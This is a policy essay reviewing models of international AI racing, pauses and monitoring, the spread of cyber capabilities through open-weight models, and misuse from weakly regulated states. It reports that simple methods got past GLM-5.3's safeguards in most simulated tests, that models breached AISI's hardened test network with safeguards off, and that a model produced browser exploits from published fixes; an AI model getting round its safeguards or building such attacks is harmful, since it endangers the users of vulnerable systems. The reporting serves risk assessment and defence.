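Everything before the plus sign is the follower's own research. It starts at speed *a* and grows at rate γ as the follower gets more compute, and φ represents the help that better AI gives to researchers. The term after the plus sign is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap, and Gan sets δ at 10.6%. Diffusion stops if the follower catches up.

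Now suppose the leader halts. Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide and fades as it closes, so the follower slows down as it approaches. If its own research proceeds at a constant speed *a* and the gap at the start is *G*, the catch-up time is

*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* = δ*G*/*a*

Here *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts. In Gan's main example, a follower that is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion needs 12 months to catch a halted leader.

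Gan calculated the 81% rather than measuring it, taking the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and working out how much diffusion would make them consistent. In the simpler formula, a four-month lag with the same catch-up time would imply 94%, and an eight-month lag would imply 58%. Measured lags between real models can replace the six-month figure, but there is no similar measurement for the catch-up time because nobody has observed a leader halt.

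A follower with as much compute as the leader would be much harder to hold off. If it were six months behind and relied entirely on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months rather than six, because computers would have improved since the leader made the same progress.

A leader that slows down without stopping can keep its lead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the main example, the follower's research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed when the two are equally capable, so the leader would stay ahead even with less than 1% of its compute in research. But it would then have almost no time to respond to a surprise.

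### Safety rules that backfire

A government might regulate its own companies well and still make the world more dangerous. Gan compared several policies for the leader while the follower raced. Without any of these policies, the leader puts 50% of its compute into research and 5% into safety, and customers use the other 45%.

| Leader's policy | Global risk of catastrophe | Starting with the leader | Starting with the follower | Global risk if danger outlasts the leader's finish |
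|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 25% of compute for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| Doing research with models from some months earlier | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

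If the leader had no rival, the risk ceiling would lower its own risk from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models would lower it to 68%. When the follower is racing, both policies raise the global risk because they slow the leader late in the period, when its models are most capable. The follower, which has no such rule, then draws close at the most dangerous level. The policy with 5% for research avoids this by spreading the delay over the whole period.

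All columns but the last assume that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country finishes, perhaps because that country uses its AI to protect the world. The last column assumes that the follower's risk continues until the follower finishes too, and in that case none of these policies gets the total risk below 86%. The ranking of the policies therefore depends on a guess about what the winner would do, and the models of takeoff contain no evidence on that.

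### When an agreement stops paying for itself

If both countries pause, neither falls behind because of it, and both can continue safety research. A 12-month mutual pause lowers the global risk to 27%, hardly better than the 29% the leader could achieve alone. But an agreement can allow a longer pause. A 24-month mutual pause lowers the risk to 7%, and a 36-month one to 2.3%, again assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger.

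Either country may cheat on a pause. Gan assigns invented values to the possible outcomes. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep a 36-month pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances without being caught, it gets 3.2 and the country that keeps waiting gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose that inspectors uncover a secret advance at an average rate of *m* findings per month, and that the other country has *w* months in which to respond. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − exp(−*mw*). A cheat who is caught ends up in an open race, worth 1.0. Cheating is therefore no better than complying if

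*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)]/*w* ≈ 0.383/*w*

But monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation, so *m* can be at most 0.056. Both conditions hold only if *w* is at least 6.89 months.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret, which is long enough for worthwhile monitoring to deter an attempt. But computers keep improving during the pause, so a later attempt would take less time even though the gap between the models has not changed. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. It falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on, the burden of enough monitoring to deter cheating would outweigh the benefits of the agreement.

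Gan varied the assumptions one at a time:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
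| The leader would get 55% of control in an open race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

Equal safety research helps because it makes cooperation less risky, which makes cheating less attractive and monitoring more worthwhile. With monitoring at half the cost, the calculation stops applying at month 31.8, because from then on the pause is scheduled to end before a cheater could catch up. Cooperation does not break down at that point. The AI Futures Project's own proposal, Plan A, has a five-year pause, longer than any of these.

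These dates are much less certain than their decimal places suggest. Gan says there is no evidence to guide estimates of how much governments value survival and control. When Gan replaced the invented risks in the game with those of the 75% scenario, the agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing would be so dangerous that the leader would prefer to keep waiting even if a rival broke the agreement, and a rival who knew this would not be deterred. With a full-speed risk of 25%, the agreement lasted only 0.1 months because there was less to gain from it.

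The game also treats a country as having lost once a rival passes its frozen models. In the main example, however, a follower that cheated from the start would pass the leader during the pause but finish the race second, after the leader restarted on schedule. At the start, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating would catch only 32% of cheats in time. A government that wanted to catch more would need more monitoring, and the agreement would end sooner.

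These objections do not change the direction of the effect. A pause becomes easier to break as compute grows, and a government that looks only at the gap between the two countries' models will not notice this.

### One careful racer among several

It is less clear what one racer can achieve by slowing down when there are more than two. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same takeoff model to companies within one country. In the model, three companies compete for a commercial prize, and each takes into account only a third of the risk its speed creates. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. The risk is 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five. If the three companies followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%.

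A single company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, but it does not always make the others race harder. When all the companies start level, a small slowdown by one leads the others to slow down too if the ratio of the prize to what each company has at stake anyway is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of companies. Any prize meets this condition when there are two companies, but with four the prize must be more than eight times the stake, so a company that slows down has more influence over a single rival than over several.

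Some of Gan's results fit those of Stafford and colleagues. If every company has to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the risk falls only to 54%, because the companies respond by racing faster. Gan also finds that if all companies published their findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. This seems to conflict with the usual worry about diffusion, but Gan notes that foreign rivals would receive the findings too. In the two-country model, halving diffusion to the follower lowers the global risk by 11 percentage points if the leader uses the extra time to pause longer.

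### What people did in a laboratory race

All these results assume that players calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play an AI race game for money. Of the 471 participants they recruited online, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

Each participant played a technology company in a race against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and immediately paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The winner received a prize worth £2, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. This risk rose with the share of Unsafe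 choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Both hypotheses the researchers registered in advance failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe 56% of the time, the same as those facing 60%, and people who liked gambling in a separate task were no more likely to choose it. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference.

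In an unplanned analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 70%. In the preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the estimated effect of the opponent's choice was less than half as large as in the comparable unplanned analysis and just missed statistical significance.

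The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (*p* = 0.048). The effect was not significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices, and a simpler analysis of all the rounds does not show it. The rules may also have encouraged it, because only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe without that risk.

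The experiment gives modest support to one step in the argument about states, that people tend to answer recklessness with recklessness. It cannot show that competition made participants reckless, because every participant had a competitor. Unlike a dangerous AI, an Unsafe choice did not put the other player at risk. Governments also have more time, more advisers and far more to lose than someone playing for £2, although this may not always make them calmer.

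### A small holdout and a near-equal rival

In these models, a small state that stays outside an agreement gives the great powers little reason to race. In Gan's simpler formula, a follower with a six-month lag takes 12 months to catch up. If its own research is cut to a tenth while the gap and diffusion stay the same, catching up takes about 28 months, and if it is cut to a hundredth, about 45 months. Growing compute would shorten both times, but the leaders would still have a long time to notice the holdout and restart. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard that is too far behind to win does not gamble. A great power might still use a small holdout as an excuse to race, or secretly move some of its own research there, but the main concern would then be the great power.

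A long pause, however, brings the small state closer to the frontier. Even with no research of its own, it would close 72% of the gap in a year if diffusion happened at the rate Gan assumes and it had the compute to use what it learned. It would never overtake the leaders, but it might acquire an ability that its terrorists or criminals could misuse. This harm is direct and depends on how quickly abilities spread.

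A near-equal rival could catch a halted leader in about four months. In Gan's example, no agreement with such a rival is possible at the original cost of monitoring, but one could at least begin at half that cost. If the rival is also hostile, Stafford and colleagues consider it the kind of laggard most likely to cut corners. Such a rival could undo the leader's restraint, and no number of careful small states would make up for it.

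In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival's refusal to slow down justifies racing only while the hazard is below the upper cutoff. Two governments that disagreed only about the size of the hazard could therefore respond differently to the same refusal, with only the one that thought the hazard was smaller choosing to race.

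## How fast dangerous capabilities spread

A small state has almost no chance of being the first to build the most capable AI, but people there may be able to get hold of something dangerous anyway. Almost no state can train a powerful model, but many more can run one that a foreign company has already trained.

### Who can build a frontier model

SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, tracks data centres building by building. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, its analysts Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) put data-centre capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China. The rest of Asia and the Pacific has about 15, Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined have about 14, and Latin America has about 2. The United States and China therefore have roughly 72% of the total, although these figures include data centres that do no AI work.

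Electrical capacity makes China look stronger in AI than it is, because Chinese chips do less computing with the same power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to study a data centre in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. They estimated that the site, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

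Comparing two sites leaves out each country's other sites, but chip production is similarly lopsided. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia, the leading American chip company. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI, the research group behind both studies, calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

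Chinese companies partly make up for this by renting Nvidia chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that draws on the South China Morning Post, puts the rented capacity at the equivalent of about one million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A state that could never build a frontier model itself, but has cheap electricity and lax laws, could therefore host the chips a foreign company uses to train one.

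Training also gets cheaper as chips improve and developers learn to use less compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two consequences. The access effect is that more actors can afford to train a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that every actor, including the richest, gets a better model for the same money.

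Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by two thirds each year, and that a leader spends $1 billion on training while a follower spends $100 million. The follower can match the leader's present model after about 25 months. By then the leader's $1 billion buys ten times as much training as it does now, so the leader has a much better model. The leader will usually reach a dangerous ability first, which gives it a chance to warn others. But someone who wants to do harm only needs a model good enough to do it, and falling costs eventually let the follower afford that model, however far ahead the leader is.

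### Running a model that someone else built

Someone who downloads a model skips the training and pays only to run it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, compares what several models cost to run on a simulated cyberattack. Each run used 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A run cost about $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which are closed models from Anthropic. It cost an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, both open-weight models from Chinese companies.

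The largest open-weight models need servers, which a user can rent. Smaller ones run on a good home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models of this size match the frontier within a year or less.

If someone publishes a model's weights, its dangerous abilities will probably be within reach of most states, whether their rules are lax or strict, within a few months or years of those abilities first appearing. Strict laws may still help the police catch people who misuse a model. Whether anyone can download the model depends on the laws of the country where the developer publishes it, and the strongest open-weight models come from China and the United States. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Mozilla, a long-standing supporter of open software, also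 describes what people could lose under a ban. For example, farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants where there is no signal.

The safeguards of open-weight models are often weak as well as removable. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple methods got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same methods failed against Anthropic's models with their safeguards on. The paper appeared on the website of Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3. However, AISI, which sells no models, also found that safeguards hardly got in the way when it tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro.

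### How far behind open-weight models are

The capability lag is the time between the first model reaching a level of ability and a follower's model matching it. When the follower's model is open-weight, the lag is roughly how long the ability is available only through companies that can monitor their customers and close accounts.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on a common scale. For each major open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight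 model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag of open-weight models depends on the day it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. Earlier releases show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days.

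The measured lag also depends on the test. On Epoch AI's general index of model ability, the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Since developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, the longer lag may be more accurate.

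Mozilla estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. By its figures, that length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, the lag would vanish in about eleven months, but Raschka's dates give no sign that it is shrinking.

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed models in cybersecurity than in general ability, and cybersecurity skill matters more to someone who wants to break into computers. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) compares models on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on that index, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

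AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that would normally require a specialist with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best closed models released four months before it. The second was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It gives less weight to the network results because it has fewer such tests, and it thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models.

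A later comparison shows a similar lag at a higher level of ability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports tests on three new networks with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did about as well on them as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

All these studies compare released models. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones. Open-weight models are therefore probably further behind the best existing models than behind the best publicly available ones.

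### Distillation and chip controls

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, even though the United States would keep a large advantage in compute. Distillation may partly explain this. A developer sends a great many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This saves a lot of the compute and experimentation that went into the stronger model. The developer needs only enough access to ask the questions, not the stronger model's weights.

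*AI*, a newsletter post about American restrictions on China (Parekh, 2026), lists three American resources that helped Chinese companies keep up: Nvidia chips smuggled into China, Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside it, and the outputs of the best American models. Since the companies had all three at once, it is hard to tell how far behind they would be without distillation, which means training on those outputs. A company could prevent the distillation of its best model by keeping it for internal use, but then nobody else would benefit from it.

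American export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries' data centres. According to Parekh, the American government and AI companies moved in November 2026 to block these rentals, chip smuggling and distillation together. If this works, it will limit what a third country can offer as a host, at least while it depends on American technology.

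Parekh's post shows the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine. A few days later, Raschka put the lead at about three months, which doesn't show any growth yet. If the lead does grow, open-weight models may fall further behind the frontier. But American companies can publish weights too, and Amazon's Ergo trails the frontier by about six months, so the lag may not grow beyond that.

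Future American governments could also reverse the chip export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations, which favours keeping them, estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. And chip controls do little about models whose weights are already public.

### A test on a hardened network

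A lag of a few months matters more for some capabilities than for others. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results from Zero Energy, a much harder network. It had stronger security controls and, unlike the earlier network, no weaknesses planted for a model to find.

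Without human help, two OpenAI models broke into a test network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had spent five months designing, building and securing (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to last "a lot longer".

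The test conditions favoured the attacker. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not represent what OpenAI's customers can do. The results are a better guide to what people could do with an open-weight model of the same ability, since they could remove its safeguards themselves.

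The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reports that GPT-6 Astra was unveiled on 3 September 2026. If AISI's lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model would match it between early January and early April 2027. Barry's lag of six to seven months would put the date in March or early April, and the longest lag on private benchmarks, ten months, would put it in July. These dates are rough inferences from past lags, and neither AISI nor Epoch AI has forecast them.

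These dates could be wrong for several reasons. OpenAI delayed public access to GPT-6 Astra, and counting from its release to customers would make all the dates later. In July, AISI warned that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that closed models had made that spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched a closed model from June, which suggests that they can, but neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Chip controls may slow the Chinese developers, and a developer that built such a model could decide not to publish the weights.

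### The time defenders have

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when an AI ability first appears and when it becomes widely available. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (Toner, 2025), she argues that keeping such abilities scarce permanently is unrealistic, and that governments should use the buffer to build defences. The capability lag of open-weight models is a good estimate of the buffer's length, but a six-month buffer is enough only if the necessary defences can be put in place within six months.

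Anthropic tried to create a buffer of this kind in April 2026 by giving only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues also consider strong at building complete cyberattacks without human help. The defenders had a head start of about four months. Uren (2026) had already argued in June that progress in open-weight models was making the debate over who should have access to Mythos moot.

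A wave of critical flaws in widely used software, made public in October, partly tested the buffer. The affected software included PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and GitLab, a platform where developers store code. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) wrote on 30 October that developers were building fixes and that the chaos had so far affected only those who run large digital products. He also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to attacks were strained, and took this as a sign that the system was working.

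By Lambert's account, the defences were strained but had not collapsed. However, Lambert wrote soon after the disclosures, and break-ins can stay hidden for much longer. Defenders also face a second, much shorter deadline, because attackers can exploit a flaw from the time they learn of it until each user installs the fix. A large company may have staff who can respond within hours, but a hospital in a country with few computer specialists may not. States with little capacity could therefore suffer more from the spread of these abilities than they contribute to it.

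Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how short that deadline can be. Software makers often publish a fix before it reaches their users. In that interval, the AI model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six successive releases of the Firefox browser. Each attack took less than two days and about $1,000 of compute, although the researchers spent over $100,000 in total, including preparation. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed at about the same total cost. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they can deliver them, and deliver them faster. Unlike a limit on compute, this requires no agreement with other states.

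In early October, before most of these events, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, with little public evidence that much had changed. By 30 October, Lambert still largely held that view, but less confidently. Lambert noted that finding a flaw is only one of several steps towards doing harm, but conceded that "fine" might not be the right word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs.

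Lambert's evidence counts against an immediate disaster. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states, but no such disaster followed in the first weeks after an open-weight model came close to matching Mythos. This is weak evidence about models like GPT-6 Astra, which can break into a network that AISI built to withstand attack. Open-weight models also help defenders, including those in countries whose institutions Anthropic would never have selected as partners.

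There is much less public evidence on how quickly dangerous abilities in biology spread. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit, in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on both biological and cyber tasks. It refused none of the biological tasks, which had both peaceful and harmful uses. Defense is harder in biology than in software because defenders cannot make a vaccine against a virus that nobody has built yet. They can stockpile protective equipment, monitor sewage for new diseases and have DNA manufacturers screen their orders, but doing all of that worldwide would probably take much longer than four to seven months.

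## Harm from places with weak rules

Cheap, capable models let people in a badly regulated country do harm abroad, but that does not mean they have done much. By the end of 2026 there was some evidence, mostly about fraud, cybercrime, propaganda and sexual imagery.

### Does activity move to where the law is lax?

If a strict law in one country only drives a dangerous activity into another, a handful of lax states could undo everyone else's rules. AI companies have sometimes hinted that they might move. Reuters reported in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the rules being drafted there. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said a few days later that it had no plans to leave. In 2025 Anthropic warned the US government that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes this among the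 industry's pleas for lighter regulation, but Anthropic was warning about a shortage of electricity. Evidence that any leading developer has moved to escape a safety law is hard to find.

There is better evidence from cryptocurrency. In July 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, concluded that the tokens of an online investment fund called The DAO were securities. Many start-ups were raising money by selling tokens of their own, and they now had reason to expect that American securities law applied to them too. Europe had no comparable crackdown, and places such as Malta were courting the business. Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, counted token sales in eight regions of the world for every month from 2014 to 2021. Their totals give these monthly averages:

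| | Before July 2017 | From July 2017 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2.6 | 18.7 | 7.2 times |
| Average of the other seven regions | 0.5 | 2.7 | 5.4 times |

Europe gained 16.1 sales a month and the average other region gained 2.2. The difference, about 14 sales a month, is the main estimate of the shift towards Europe.

That figure overstates the shift. Token sales boomed everywhere after mid-2017, and a region that starts with more sales adds more even if nobody moves. If Europe's sales had grown only as fast as the rest of the world's, it would have had about 14.1 a month instead of 18.7, so only about 4.5 need another explanation. Europe's share of all sales rose from 43% to 50%. Sharma and colleagues still found a statistically significant increase when they compared proportional growth.

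A few welcoming jurisdictions accounted for much of the shift. Excluding six crypto hubs, including Switzerland, Malta and Estonia, lowers the estimate from 13.9 to 5.7. The same calculation gives North America a small gain of 1.3 sales a month, though one might expect a loss if American issuers had left in large numbers. Sharma and colleagues make no strong causal claim, and some issuers may have registered in one country while working in another.

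The other episode concerns stablecoins, tokens designed to keep the value of a dollar. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires a stablecoin's issuer to be authorised. The issuer of USDC, the second-largest stablecoin, obtained authorisation. The issuer of USDT, the largest, did not apply, and several exchanges stopped offering USDT to European users, with a wave of removals on 31 March 2025. *Does Regulation Bite at Gateways?* (Borri and Shakhnov, 2026) compared four exchanges with a substantial European audience with ten more global ones, over the 15 days before and after 1 April.

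On the four exchanges, USDC's share of trading in the two coins rose by about six percentage points relative to the global exchanges. Trading in USDT, the unauthorised coin, fell by about 20% on the same comparison, while USDC trading hardly changed. Across all 14 exchanges, however, USDC's share rose only from 17.7% to 18.2%, and total USDT trading grew. So the rule had an effect where companies obeyed it, but almost none on the world total. The exact sizes are uncertain because one group had only four exchanges and the data cover only a month.

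A frontier AI developer is much harder to move than a token sale. A trader can change exchanges in minutes, but few small states could supply what it takes to train a frontier model. The developer also wants customers in the rich countries whose laws it would be escaping. Chinese companies do rent Nvidia chips abroad, but to avoid American export controls, not safety rules at home. So the crypto results probably overstate how readily frontier developers would leave. They may be a better guide to small services built on an existing model.

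Websites that use AI to undress people in photographs are services of this kind. An EU ban on them took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), nine of the ten most popular sites were still online that afternoon, and the only one that seemed to be offline was subject to Estonian law. The sites received over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, adds that nobody can verify the sites' safeguards. The first day is a poor test of a ban, but the pattern resembles the one in stablecoins, where the rule affected those within its reach.

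Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, found that most of the harm from sexual deepfakes comes from small sites, often offshore, while the EU's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, including about one in six of the women. That count includes leftover search results and pages that advertise an undressing tool next to a politician's biography. They found manipulated images of eight members, all women, still online.

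Even an offshore site depends on companies elsewhere. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) describes a study of sexual-deepfake sites whose operators used well-known companies for hosting, security certificates, advertising and email. In September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney seized the domain names of 12 such sites, which hosted videos of more than 1,200 people (Greig, *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*, 2026). A prosecutor can do this without help from the country where the operator lives, although the operator may return under a new name.

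### Deregulating for fear of rivals

One country's lax rules can also weaken another's even if no company moves. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for governments loosening their rules because they fear a less regulated rival will get ahead. Senator Ted Cruz made the case for this in 2025, saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the US government that US state AI laws could undermine national security. Abiri finds a narrower version in China, which in 2023 dropped a proposed licensing requirement for generative AI but kept its strict rules on content.

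Abiri accepts national security as a goal but argues that deregulation does not serve it. Giving up safety rules for the sake of security would make sense only if the rules slowed development enough to matter, the lead gained by deregulating lasted, and being first added more security than hurried, lightly governed AI took away.

Abiri cites a public ranking of chatbots on which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. On a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. Scores on such tests bunch together near the maximum, which can make a lag look smaller. Raschka's comparison of release dates, which avoids this problem, still put the best Chinese open-weight model only about three months behind.

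A short lead supports Abiri only up to a point, however. If a leader is three months ahead of its rival, a rule that delays it by three months erases the lead, and a government that considers the lead decisive will object to the rule all the more. The strength of that objection depends largely on whether safety rules slow companies down. Most research on regulation and innovation, as Abiri acknowledges, concerns environmental rules, which seem to have had small effects on competitiveness. Those findings may be a poor guide to the effects of a rule that makes a company hold back its best model.

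The pressure that Abiri describes comes from great powers watching each other, not from small states with lax rules.

### States that tolerate or sponsor misuse

North Korea is probably the clearest example of a state that profits from computer crime abroad. In February 2025 the FBI blamed it for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The announcement did not mention AI. The FBI had also blamed North Korea for a theft of about $620 million in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so the country was already skilled at such thefts.

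AI has made more difference to another North Korean scheme, in which workers use false identities to get remote jobs at Western companies and send their pay home. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that some of these workers used its model Claude to pass interviews and do the work, and seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally without it. The regime previously had to train such workers for years, a bottleneck that AI removed. The scheme also needed help from inside the United States. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states, where accomplices kept company laptops running so that the workers appeared to be in the country.

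The scam compounds of Southeast Asia match Harari's description of weak states more closely. Criminal groups run them in places where the government is absent or willing to ignore them. In May 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned the Karen National Army, a militia in Myanmar that it accused of leasing land to scammers and protecting them. *Inflection Point* (United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, 2025) estimated the industry's annual profits at just under $40 billion. It also described scammers moving to more remote areas and to other continents when the police closed in, a fairly pure form of regulatory arbitrage. The Treasury estimated that Americans alone lost at least $10 billion in 2024 to scams run from the region.

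Most of this scamming relied on cheap and often captive labour. In August 2023 the UN's human rights office estimated that criminals were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online scams. Since then, scammers have used AI to translate, write messages and fake faces and voices. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that the criminals and propagandists it had caught mostly "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to check for scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. If AI replaces the captive workers, scammers may no longer need a compound or a militia to guard it, and the weakness of any one state will matter less.

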